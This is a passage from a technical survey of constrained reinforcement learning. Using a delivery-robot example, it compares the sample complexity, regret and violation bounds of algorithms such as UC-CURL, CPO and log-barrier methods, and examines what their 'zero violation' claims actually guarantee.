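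Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use such a simulator with a fixed margin. A fixed margin works because only the final policy has to be safe, and the algorithm can match the margin to the planned number of samples. The margin reduces the expected violation allowed by their guarantee from a small amount to zero, but this expectation also averages over training runs. If half of the runs returned a policy with a cost of 1 and half returned one with a cost of 3, the average would be 2 and the robot's limit would count as met.

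They tested the algorithm on a simulated queue with room for five customers and two constraints. Over 200 runs of 100,000 steps each, the version with a margin satisfied the constraints on average and earned about as much reward as the version without one.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives a guarantee for the individual policy. The agent knows the rewards and costs and samples every state-action pair equally often. It builds a model from the samples and plans in it with a multiplier and a tightened limit. With high probability, the policy it returns stays within the real limit and earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

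"Zero violation" in these papers therefore applies only to the trained policy. For the robot, the count below comes to 10 million simulated tries of each action in each location, including every action that leads into deep water, so nobody could collect these data safely with a real robot.

### The price of meeting the limit exactly

Vaswani and colleagues compare this strict requirement with a relaxed one, under which the final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. They use discounted totals, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples is of order

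$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (relaxed)}, \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\rho^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (strict)}.$$

With the robot's 80 state-action pairs, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\rho = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the relaxed version needs 8 million samples and the strict version needs 800 million. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.1 raises the strict figure to 80 billion and leaves the relaxed figure unchanged.

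The difference comes from how accurately the agent must estimate costs. If a cost estimate is wrong by $e$, the agent may reject the best policy as unsafe and settle for one that earns up to $e/((1-\gamma)\rho)$ less reward. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, it has to estimate costs to within $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\rho$. For the robot, that means to within 0.01 instead of 0.1, which accounts for the hundredfold increase in samples. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for $\gamma$ close to 1, so no algorithm can avoid needing the extra samples in the worst case.

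Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find the same pattern for long-run averages. Their sample counts depend on two quantities that the user must bound in advance. $B$ is the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep visiting, and the other, here called $W$, measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward or cost. The strict version takes $1/\rho^2$ times as many samples as the relaxed one, where $\rho$ is now slack per step. The robot's slack of 1 over ten steps is 0.1 per step, which again gives a factor of 100.

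Their policy picks one fixed rule at random at the start and follows it forever. A robot that drew the fast route with probability one third would formally satisfy the constraint, but if it drew that route, it would exceed the limit for as long as it operated.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that an agent can reach similar counts without a simulator. With the same values as before, it needs about 8 million real episodes for the relaxed version and 800 million for the strict one. The final policy meets the limit with high probability, but earlier policies may not, and the paper's measure of violation during learning allows cancellation.

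| Work | Source of data | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, rescaled by Vaswani and colleagues | simulator | $SA/((1-\gamma)^4\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^6\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Vaswani and colleagues | simulator | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Wei, Li and Yang | simulator | $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA(B+W)/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ |
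| Liu, Li and Yang | real episodes | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\rho^2\varepsilon^2)$ |

### When the simulator is wrong

All the simulator results assume that the simulator has exactly the same transition probabilities as the real world. Their margins cover only the error from using a finite number of samples. For the robot, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Vaswani and colleagues' margin is at most 0.0005.

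Suppose the simulator misplaces 2% of the probability at every step, for example because it underestimates how often the wheels slip. A slip at the first step can make the other nine steps wet, which adds at most $0.02 \times 9 = 0.18$ to the expected cost. A slip at the second step adds at most 0.16, and so on, for a total of at most $0.02 \times 45 = 0.9$. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 2 in the simulator could therefore have an expected cost of 2.9 in the building. More simulated data would not help, because it would only make the agent's estimates of the wrong probabilities more precise.

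If the designers know how wrong the simulator can be, they can tighten the limit to allow for it. With an error of 2%, the simulated cost could be at most 1.1, so the cautious route would qualify if it costs 1 in the simulator. With an error of 3%, the limit would be 0.65 and the cautious route would no longer qualify. *SPiDR* (2025) addresses the hardest form of this problem, in which a policy has to meet the real limit on its first use. The agent can train in many versions of the simulated environment but gets no data from the real one.

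Another option is to test the policy in the real world before relying on it. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows how the two kinds of error interact. A less accurate simulator, or a smaller margin in simulation, leaves a policy with less guaranteed slack, which raises the bound on the real data needed to test it. For example, a route with a simulated cost of 1 has a guaranteed slack of 0.55 if the simulator's error is 1%, but only 0.1 if it is 2%. If the slack is no larger than guaranteed and the measured average equals the true cost, then by a standard bound for averages, confirming with 95% confidence that the route is safe takes about 500 real runs in the first case and about 15,000 in the second.

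The paper's method, Dejavu, starts from a safe policy and replaces it with better ones over time. In three test environments, with 20 training runs each, it met its safety requirement and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. The "real" environments were also simulated, so the experiments do not show how well the method handles unanticipated errors. A policy trained in a simulator can also serve as a fallback while another policy learns in the real world, but the fallback needs the same allowance for the simulator's errors.

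## Long-run average constraints: what mixing and hitting times supply

So far the delivery robot has returned to its dock after every ten steps, so each episode tested one policy from the same starting point. Many systems never reset. Suppose the robot now drives without a break, and its limit applies to the long-run share of steps on wet floor. For a policy $\pi$ this average is

$$J_c(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} c(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

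and the constraint is $J_c(\pi) \le \tau$. Two wet steps in ten become a limit of 0.2 per step. The cautious route has an average of 0.1, so its slack is 0.1 per step.

The agent takes $T$ steps and changes its policy along the way. Theorists usually measure the violation as the sum of $c(s_t,a_t) - \tau$ over all $T$ steps, or as the positive part of that sum. Both measure net violation, since steps where $c$ is below $\tau$ offset steps where it is above. Zero violation during learning would mean that every policy the agent runs has a long-run average within the limit.

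Even that would not be quite enough, because a long-run average ignores a policy's first steps. Suppose a wet corridor, one step long, joins two dry rooms. One policy takes the robot to the left room and keeps it there, and another does the same with the right room, so both have a long-run cost of zero. But a robot that switches between them every two steps spends half its time in the corridor, and it meets the limit of 0.2 only if it keeps each policy for at least five steps. On an unbroken trajectory, the cost also depends on how long the effects of the previous policy last.

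### Ergodic, unichain and weakly communicating problems

The theory needs some assumption about how the agent can move between states. The strongest common one is that the problem is ergodic. Under every policy, the agent then keeps returning to every state, and not in a fixed rhythm. The robot's building would be ergodic if its wheels slipped so unpredictably that no policy could keep it out of any location for ever. (Moldovan and Abbeel used the word for a weaker property, that some policy leads from any state to any other.)

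In a unichain problem, each deterministic policy eventually enters a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. It may leave other states and never return to them. For example, if the robot always leaves the loading bay and can never re-enter it, but the rest of the building is ergodic, the problem is unichain but not ergodic.

Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, call a problem weakly communicating if, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, each state can be reached from any other under some policy. The building with two rooms is weakly communicating but not unichain, because a policy of always staying in the current room can keep the robot in either one. If one room were wet, this policy's long-run cost would be 0 or 1 depending on where the robot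 started.

Every ergodic problem is unichain, and every unichain problem is weakly communicating. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (Chen, Jain and Luo, 2022) states that learning is impossible in general unless the problem is at least weakly communicating, even without constraints. All three assumptions rule out the flooded basement that the robot can enter but never leave.

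In an ergodic problem, every policy keeps returning to every state, so no policy can avoid a dangerous state forever. Results for ergodic problems therefore suit limits on average delay or power use, but not a rule that a car must never collide.

### Two measures of time

The mixing time measures how quickly the agent's starting point stops mattering. Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the long-run share of steps that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $P_\pi^t(s,\cdot)$ be the distribution over states $t$ steps after a start in $s$. Chen and colleagues define

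$$t_{\text{mix}} = \max_\pi\, \min\left\{t \ge 1 : \big\|P_\pi^t(s,\cdot) - \mu_\pi\big\|_1 \le \tfrac14 \ \text{ for all } s\right\}, \qquad t_{\text{hit}} = \max_\pi \max_s \frac{1}{\mu_\pi(s)}.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all states. The second quantity, the hitting time, is the inverse of the smallest long-run share of steps that any policy spends in any state. If $t_{\text{hit}} = 100$, every policy spends at least 1% of its steps in each state. Whatever policy it learns, a robot with five wet locations then spends at least 5% of its time on wet floor.

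Suppose that under some policy a robot on dry floor moves onto wet floor with probability 0.05 per step, and a robot on wet floor moves off it with probability 0.2. The long-run share of steps on wet floor is $0.05/(0.05+0.2) = 0.2$, which equals the limit. If the robot starts on wet floor, the probability that it is on wet floor $t$ steps later is $0.2 + 0.8\times 0.75^t$. The distance in the definition is twice the second term, and it drops below $\tfrac14$ after 7 steps. The inverse of the long-run wet share is 5.

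These numbers depend on the definition used. Zurek and colleagues measure mixing time until the distance falls to $\tfrac12$, which takes the robot 5 steps. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) uses "mixing time" to mean $T_M$, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the worst policy. In the example, a robot on dry floor takes 20 steps on average to reach wet floor, so $T_M$ is 20. A value taken from one paper may therefore be several times too large or too small for another paper's algorithm.

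### Why the agent needs them

Suppose the agent runs the example policy for ten steps to estimate its average cost. The expected estimate is 0.50 if it starts on wet floor and 0.12 if it starts on dry floor. The true long-run average is 0.2, so the same policy can look clearly unsafe or comfortably safe depending on where the trial starts. The starting point adds at most 3.2 to the expected total cost however long the trial lasts, so over 1,000 steps it shifts the expected average by no more than about 0.003. The mixing time indicates how many early steps to discard and how long to run a policy.

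Neighbouring steps also resemble each other. A robot on wet floor will probably still be there at the next step, so a hundred steps contain much less information than a hundred independent observations. In the example, it takes about 700 steps to estimate the average cost as accurately as 100 independent observations. An agent that knows the mixing time can space its samples far enough apart to treat them as nearly independent.

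The mixing time also limits how much the starting state can affect future cost. Without episodes there is no total cost to compare, so theorists use the expected cost above the long-run average, summed over all future steps. This sum is 3.2 for a start on wet floor and −0.8 for a start on dry floor. The span is the gap between the highest and lowest values, here 4. In an ergodic problem, it is at most of order $t_{\text{mix}}$.

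The span determines how much harm a wrong transition probability can do, as the episode length $H$ did in the proof for OptPess-LP. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent plans with an estimated model, which may not be ergodic even if the real environment is, so the model's span can be much larger than the environment's. They found an error on this point in early versions of Agarwal and colleagues' work. Agarwal and colleagues thank them in a footnote and use a corrected proof.

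The hitting time matters because the agent needs data about every state. If the agent visits a state on 1% of steps, it collects few samples there and has to wait for each one.

### An epoch longer than the whole run

Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, a monograph on this setting, describe a method that uses both times. It suits policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and changes them once per epoch. Within an epoch the policy stays fixed, and the agent

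1. finds a visit to state $s$ and adds up rewards and costs over a window of $N = 4\,t_{\text{mix}}\log_2 T$ steps,
2. skips another $N$ steps, so that the next window is nearly independent,
3. looks for the next visit to $s$ and repeats,
4. compares windows that began with different actions, to estimate which actions are better than average in that state.

To estimate the average cost, the algorithm discards the first $N$ steps of the epoch and averages the rest. It then adjusts the policy's parameters and the multiplier, as in other primal-dual methods.

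With $t_{\text{mix}} = 10$ and a million steps in total, $N$ is about 800. Even if the robot returned to $s$ immediately after each pause, collecting 100 windows for that state would take 160,000 steps.

The theory calls for much longer epochs. Their length is

$$16\; t_{\text{mix}}\; t_{\text{hit}}\; T^{2/5}\,(\log_2 T)^2.$$

With $t_{\text{mix}} = 10$ and $t_{\text{hit}} = 100$, the first three factors multiply to 16,000. One epoch is then longer than the entire run unless $T$ is at least about $2.4\times10^{12}$ steps, which would take about 460,000 years at the ten steps a minute used in earlier examples. A run of $10^{15}$ steps has room for 25 epochs, and so for 25 policy changes.

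Most of this length comes from the factor $T^{2/5}$, which makes the estimation errors shrink as the planned run gets longer. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for small ergodic problems doesn't use that factor, and its epochs are of order $t_{\text{mix}}t_{\text{hit}}$, up to logarithms. The monograph's method divides each window's total by the probability of the action that began it, so it multiplies the totals for an action with probability 0.01 by 100. Chen and colleagues instead average the windows for each state and combine these averages with an estimated transition model. This keeps the estimates at about the size of the mixing time, so the policy changes less abruptly from one epoch to the next.

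Both methods assume that the agent is given $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $t_{\text{hit}}$. Each is a maximum over all policies, including unsafe ones, and depends on the dynamics the agent has yet to learn. Measuring them in the building would mean running the policies that the constraint is meant to prevent. An engineer could supply a generous upper bound, but the epochs would get longer in proportion. In work without constraints, *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) requires only one known policy that mixes well and draws the agent towards it during learning, but that policy need not be safe.

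### Mirror-image buildings

Knowing these times helps the agent judge a policy it has already run, but doesn't help it choose a safe one to run first. A small change to the two-building example shows this. Suppose the robot keeps returning to a junction with doors A and B. Behind each door is a loop that leads back to the junction after nine steps. One loop is entirely wet and the other entirely dry. The robot slips through the wrong door on one trip in ten, and at every step it has the same small chance of standing still, which makes the problem ergodic.

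If the robot takes door A on a share $x$ of its trips, its long-run cost is $0.9x$ in one building and $0.9(1-x)$ in the other. The two costs add up to 0.9, so every policy is again unsafe in at least one building.

The two buildings are mirror images with the same mixing time, hitting time, spans and largest slack, so an agent that knows all of these still has to guess which door is dry. Ergodicity makes a wrong guess easier to recover from, because the wet loop always leads back to the junction.

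Chen and colleagues cite one earlier algorithm for long-run averages with no constraint violation, by Zheng and Ratliff (2020). It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraints. It is also given the transition probabilities, so it doesn't have to handle unknown dynamics, the main problem of this report. Its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$.

### What "zero" means for UC-CURL

UC-CURL, the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, combines an optimistic model with a tightened limit. It keeps a confidence set of transition models and looks for the policy and model that together promise the most reward, while the cost under that model stays below the limit by a margin

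$$\varepsilon = K\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}},$$

where $t$ is the step at which the current epoch began. A new epoch starts when the visits to some state and action in the current epoch equal all earlier visits to it. The number of epochs therefore grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The method also handles limits on curved functions of several average costs, as long as the functions are convex.

With high probability, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its total violation stays below a constant. Agarwal and colleagues call this zero violation, but they explain in a footnote that an agent "can violate constraints in the initial learning periods". So they use "zero" to mean a bounded total, which becomes negligible when divided by $T$. The monograph states that the violation is exactly zero for the same kind of algorithm, but this too is a net total.

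It is easy to see why early policies can be unsafe. The confidence set allows the probabilities of next states to differ from the estimates by a total of

$$\sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2At)}{N}}$$

after $N$ visits to a state and action. Two distributions can differ by at most 2. For the robot, with 20 locations and 4 actions, the set excludes nothing about an action at step one million unless the robot has tried that action at least 1,100 times in that location. Until then, the optimistic model may assume that the action leads straight to a dry and rewarding place.

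The margin does not prevent this. For a single ordinary cost, the constant $K$ has to be of order $T_M S\sqrt{A}$ to make up for all the errors over the run. With $T_M = 100$ this is 4,000, ignoring constants, and the margin exceeds the robot's slack of 0.1 for the first 39 billion steps. During that time, there may be no policy that meets the tightened limit in the real building. The basic theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the slack is larger than a similar product, which is also about 4,000 for the robot, but the robot's slack can never exceed 0.2. If the agent knows in advance that the run will be long enough, again about 39 billion steps for a slack of 0.1, it can use a smaller, constant margin at first.

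Since $K$ depends on $T_M$, UC-CURL needs a bound on how long the agent can take to get from one state to another. Later comparisons nevertheless list it as not needing the mixing time. Agarwal and colleagues call the choice of $K$ a major limitation. They tested several hand-picked values in runs of 100,000 steps on a queue where the agent controls arrivals and service. Larger values led to fewer violations and less reward. A variant that recomputed its policy at every step earned more reward but violated the constraints more, because it relaxed its margin sooner.

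Triple-QA extends Wei, Liu and Ying's Triple-Q to long-run averages and needs no transition model. Its net violation is also zero, but its regret is of order $T^{5/6}$.

### Multi-level Monte Carlo

*Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) gave the first regret and violation bounds for long-run averages when the policy can be a neural network. Its method, the one with the long epochs, achieves bounds of order $T^{4/5}$ for both. The agent has to know the mixing time, the hitting time and the length of the run. It also has to know a constant $\rho$ such that some policy satisfies the constraint with slack at least $\rho$, because the method caps the multiplier at $2/\rho$.

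Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*, replace the spaced windows with a technique called multi-level Monte Carlo. It gives an estimate that is right on average as often as one from a long run, but usually takes only a few steps. Let $g_n$ be the average of some quantity over the first $n$ steps of a trial. The agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and $j$ is the number of tosses. If $2^j$ is at most some maximum $M$, it runs the policy for $2^j$ steps and computes

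$$\hat g = g_1 + 2^j\,\big(g_{2^j} - g_{2^{j-1}}\big).$$

Otherwise it takes one step and uses $g_1$.

The number of tosses is $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$, which exactly offsets the factor $2^j$. In the expected value, each average therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the last:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}[g_1] + \mathbb{E}[g_2 - g_1] + \mathbb{E}[g_4 - g_2] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[g_M - g_{M/2}] = \mathbb{E}[g_M].$$

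With $M = 1{,}024$, the estimate has the same expected value as an average over 1,024 steps but takes only about ten steps on average. If the robot from the earlier example starts on wet floor, a single step overestimates its long-run cost by 0.8, while the combined estimate is too high by only 0.003 on average. But individual estimates vary more, because once in 1,024 trials the agent multiplies a difference by 1,024.

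The technique reduces the need to know the mixing time. The expected number of steps grows only logarithmically with $M$, so the agent can choose a very large $M$ without knowing how large it must be. It can also update its policy far more often than once every few trillion steps.

If Xu and colleagues' agent knows the mixing time, its average shortfall in reward and its average violation both shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Without that knowledge they shrink like $1/T^{0.5-\epsilon}$, for any small $\epsilon$ the user picks, provided that

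$$T \ \ge\ t_{\text{mix}}^{\,2/\epsilon},$$

up to constants and logarithms. For a mixing time of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ it is only $10^{10}$, but the averages then shrink like $1/T^{0.1}$, so cutting them to a tenth takes ten billion times as many steps. An agent that doesn't know its mixing time can't check the condition either.

Naskar and Aggarwal's *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (July 2026) removed the condition and extended the result to neural critics. A critic is the part of the learner that estimates how good each action is. Xu and colleagues' critic is linear in a fixed set of features. A neural critic is more flexible, but its systematic error becomes small only after long training, which is impractical to repeat after every change of policy. Naskar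 and Aggarwal therefore apply the coin-tossing trick twice, once to the length of each trial and once to the number of training steps. The critic's expected output is then the same as after a long training run, with a small fraction of the training steps on average.

Their averages shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/T^{1/4}$ for the best earlier result with a neural critic. Cutting the average to a tenth therefore takes a run 100 times as long, rather than 10,000 times. The agent does not need the mixing time, but it still needs a slack constant, and the problem must be ergodic. The bounds also contain a term for what the two networks cannot represent. This term does not shrink with more training, so the average violation may never approach zero if the networks fit the problem poorly.

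### When no policy has to visit every state

In a weakly communicating problem, a policy can stay in one part of the building. This is more realistic, but several of the usual tools no longer work. In the building with two rooms, suppose the best plan is to spend half the time in each room and almost none in the corridor. A policy that depends only on the current state can get close to this by moving very rarely. It cannot split its time equally and avoid the corridor entirely, because a robot that never enters the corridor stays in one room forever. The problem may therefore have no best policy of this kind, and the usual linear program no longer describes exactly what such policies can do.

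Chen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the run into artificial episodes and solving a linear program for each, which gives regret and violation of order $T^{2/3}$. Adding limits on the spans reduces both to order $\sqrt{T}$, but nobody knows how to solve the resulting problem efficiently.

*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, May 2026) proves that strong duality, which primal-dual methods rely on, still holds in these problems. This means that for some multiplier, the maximum of reward minus the multiplier times the constraint violation equals the best reward achievable within the cost limit. The proof is complicated by holes in the set of visit frequencies that simple policies can produce, such as the exact half-and-half split. These holes lie only on the set's boundary, and simple policies can achieve all its corners and interior points, so the linear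 program still gives the right optimal value.

They then use strong duality to analyse a primal-dual algorithm for problems with linear features. Its regret and violation are of order $T^{2/3}$, compared with $T^{3/4}$ for the best earlier efficient method. The agent must know a slack constant. Strong duality concerns the value of the best plan, so it does not limit the cost of the policies the agent runs while adjusting the multiplier.

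### Adding the running violation to the state

A changing multiplier is a problem in itself, because the value of every state changes whenever the price of cost does. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues published a state-augmentation method that replaces the multiplier with a running total. The agent keeps track of its net violation so far, $z$, and treats it as part of the state:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + c(s_t,a_t) - \tau,$$

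rounded to a grid. The reward for each step becomes

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

so the agent pays a penalty whenever it increases a positive total, and gets the penalty back when it reduces the total again. Over the whole run, all the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is the ordinary total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final net violation.

The function $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, which is curved near zero and straight further out:

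$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \le 0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0 < z \le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z - W/2) & \text{if } z > W, \end{cases} \qquad \Lambda = \frac{2}{\rho}, \quad W = \sqrt{T}.$$

If the penalty were purely quadratic, both the penalty and the errors in the analysis would grow without limit as violations accumulated. The linear part caps the penalty for a single step.

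With $\rho = 0.1$ and a million steps, the robot has $\Lambda = 20$ and $W = 1{,}000$. A wet step adds 0.8 to the total. The penalty for that step is only 0.006 units of reward at a total of zero, 1.6 at a total of 100, and 16 beyond 1,000. If the robot has built up a surplus, so that $z = -100$, it can spend the next 125 steps on wet floor without any penalty, because the method's reward lets the surplus cancel later wet steps.

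Yu and colleagues present the first efficient algorithm proven to keep both regret and net violation of order $\sqrt{T}$ in weakly communicating problems with a limited number of states. "Efficient" here means that the computing time is polynomial. It grows like $S^2AT^{5/2}$, which is roughly $10^{18}$ operations for the robot's million steps.

The agent doesn't need the mixing or hitting time, but it still has to be told

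- the reward and cost functions,
- the total number of steps, $T$,
- a slack constant, though not the policy that has this slack,
- the spans of both reward and cost under the best safe policy.

The spans partly replace the mixing time used elsewhere, and they are no easier to determine in advance. They also affect how much the agent explores. With both spans equal to 4, the robot's bonus for an unfamiliar action stays above 1, the largest possible reward per step, until the robot has tried that action in the same location about 47 billion times.

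In experiments over 32,000 steps, the method's regret and violation both grew sublinearly. One of Chen and colleagues' algorithms had negative regret in the same test because it kept violating the constraint.

Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and constraint violation at once. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved in 2010 that worst-case regret without constraints is at least of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, where the diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to get from one state to another under the fastest policy for that pair. The claim covers regret and violation together because an agent can get around such a regret bound by violating its constraint in exchange for more reward. Violations don't have to grow, since some algorithms combine regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with a constant net violation.

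### The results side by side

The table gives totals over $T$ steps, without constants, logarithms and other factors. For the two neural-network methods that bound averages, the total is that bound times $T$.

| Algorithm | Assumption about the dynamics | What the agent must know about the problem | Regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | ergodic | mixing and hitting times | $\sqrt{T}$ | constant |
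| Chen and colleagues, linear program | weakly communicating | no mixing time | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues, UC-CURL | ergodic | a bound on $T_M$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | constant, described as zero |
| Wei, Liu and Ying, Triple-QA | stronger than weakly communicating | no mixing time | $T^{5/6}$ | zero |
| Bai and colleagues (2024) | ergodic | mixing and hitting times, slack constant | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ |
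| Xu and colleagues | ergodic | mixing time, slack constant | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Xu and colleagues, mixing time unknown | ergodic | slack constant, and $T \ge t_{\text{mix}}^{2/\epsilon}$ | $T^{0.5+\epsilon}$ | $T^{0.5+\epsilon}$ |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | ergodic | slack constant | $\sqrt{T}$, plus network error | $\sqrt{T}$, plus network error |
| Yu and colleagues, duality | weakly communicating, linear features | slack constant | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
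| Yu and colleagues, state augmentation | weakly communicating | both spans, slack constant | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |

None of these algorithms gives zero violation during learning. Chen and colleagues' policy optimisation starts with a multiplier of zero and a policy that chooses every action equally often, whether or not that is safe. The other primal-dual methods also start without a penalty for violations, and the Huber potential penalises the first violations very little. UC-CURL and Triple-QA have a net violation of zero only because later slack cancels earlier violations.

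To guarantee that every policy it runs is safe, an agent would need the same kind of help as in the episodic setting, such as a known safe policy with slack. It could then also use a bound on the mixing time for safety, to decide how long to run each safe policy before switching. For example, if two safe policies each stay in a different dry room and a wet corridor connects the rooms, an agent that switches often could spend too much of its time in the corridor.

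## Policy updates small enough to stay feasible

OptPess-LP and DOPE keep the delivery robot safe by building a model of the dynamics. Policy-gradient methods have no such model and improve the policy by changing its parameters, a list of numbers $\theta$, a little at a time. To stay safe, the agent starts from a feasible policy, meaning one that meets the limit, and keeps each change too small to use up the policy's slack.

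### One safe step

Suppose the robot's expected cost changes by at most 20 for each unit of distance that $\theta$ moves. The cautious route has a slack of 1. A step of length 0.025 raises the cost by at most $20 \times 0.025 = 0.5$, so at least half the slack is left. If the cost did rise by 0.5, the next step could be only 0.0125 long to leave half the remaining slack, and if the worst case happened again, the one after that could be only 0.00625. The slack could keep halving, but it would never reach zero.

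The agent doesn't know its slack exactly, so it runs the current policy many times and uses a low estimate of the slack. The cost of a run is between 0 and 10, so by a standard bound for averages, about 35,000 runs are enough to be 99.9% sure that the true cost is no more than 0.1 above the measured average. If the measured average is 1, the agent assumes a slack of 0.9 and limits its step to 0.0225.

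The same runs show which way to step. If $C$ is the total cost of a run, the slopes of the expected cost with respect to the parameters are

$$\nabla V_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\right].$$

The transition probabilities affect how likely each run is, but they don't change with $\theta$, so they drop out of the derivative and don't appear inside the brackets. The agent can therefore estimate the slopes from its runs without estimating the transition probabilities.

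### A barrier at the limit

If the agent only followed the reward, it would head straight for the limit and then stall there, because its safe steps would shrink to nothing. Log-barrier methods avoid this by changing the objective to

$$B(\theta) = V_r(\theta) + \eta \log\big(\tau - V_c(\theta)\big), \qquad \nabla B = \nabla V_r - \frac{\eta}{\tau - V_c}\,\nabla V_c,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the slack approaches zero. In the gradient, the slack is in the denominator, so the push away from the limit grows as the slack shrinks.

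Suppose the robot's only parameter is the share $q$ of runs on which it takes the fast route. Its reward is $3 + 6q$ and its slack is $1 - 3q$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two parts of the gradient are:

| Slack | Pull of the reward | Push from the barrier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6 | −30 | −24 |

The robot settles at a slack of 0.05 and earns 4.9, slightly less than the 5 of the best safe policy. At that point the penalty weight $\eta/(\tau - V_c)$ is 2, which is also the multiplier value that made the two routes equally attractive in the primal-dual example. The barrier sets this weight from the current slack, whereas a multiplier reaches its value by adding up past violations.

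The barrier keeps the robot safe only if the step length is also limited. Without that limit, a step of 0.1 times the gradient from $q = 0$ would take the robot to $q = 0.57$, where the cost is 2.71.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

An early attempt to keep neural-network policies within a limit throughout training came from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their method, CPO, searches a trust region, which is the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most $\delta$ on average. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) CPO picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. The predictions assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, which is nearly true if the two are similar. The worst-case error gives

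$$V_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \tau + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new policy may exceed the limit by 1.27. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the figure is 140, although no policy with a cost of at most 1 per step can have a discounted total above 100.

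The theory also allows an update with no violation, which adds the worst-case error to the predicted cost before comparing the total with the limit. Achiam and colleagues did not use it because its steps would be too small in practice. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later method of the same kind, uses a trust region instead of its theoretical coefficients for the same reason.

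CPO also relies on approximations that its bound ignores. It approximates the cost with a straight line, estimates slopes and costs from a limited number of runs, and then shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If the policy becomes unsafe anyway, CPO takes a recovery step solely to reduce the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a stricter kind of constraint, but its bounds also leave out estimation error and loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

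In simulations with a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method repeatedly overshot or undershot it. Achiam and colleagues call this approximate constraint satisfaction. Their curves average over five or ten training runs, so they don't show whether every policy was safe.

### Step lengths that cover estimation error

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the barrier with a step length that does allow for estimation error. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, works for any function that the agent can measure only with noise, including the expected cost of a policy. If $u$ is a low estimate of the slack and $g$ a high estimate of how steeply the cost changes in the direction of the step, the step may be at most

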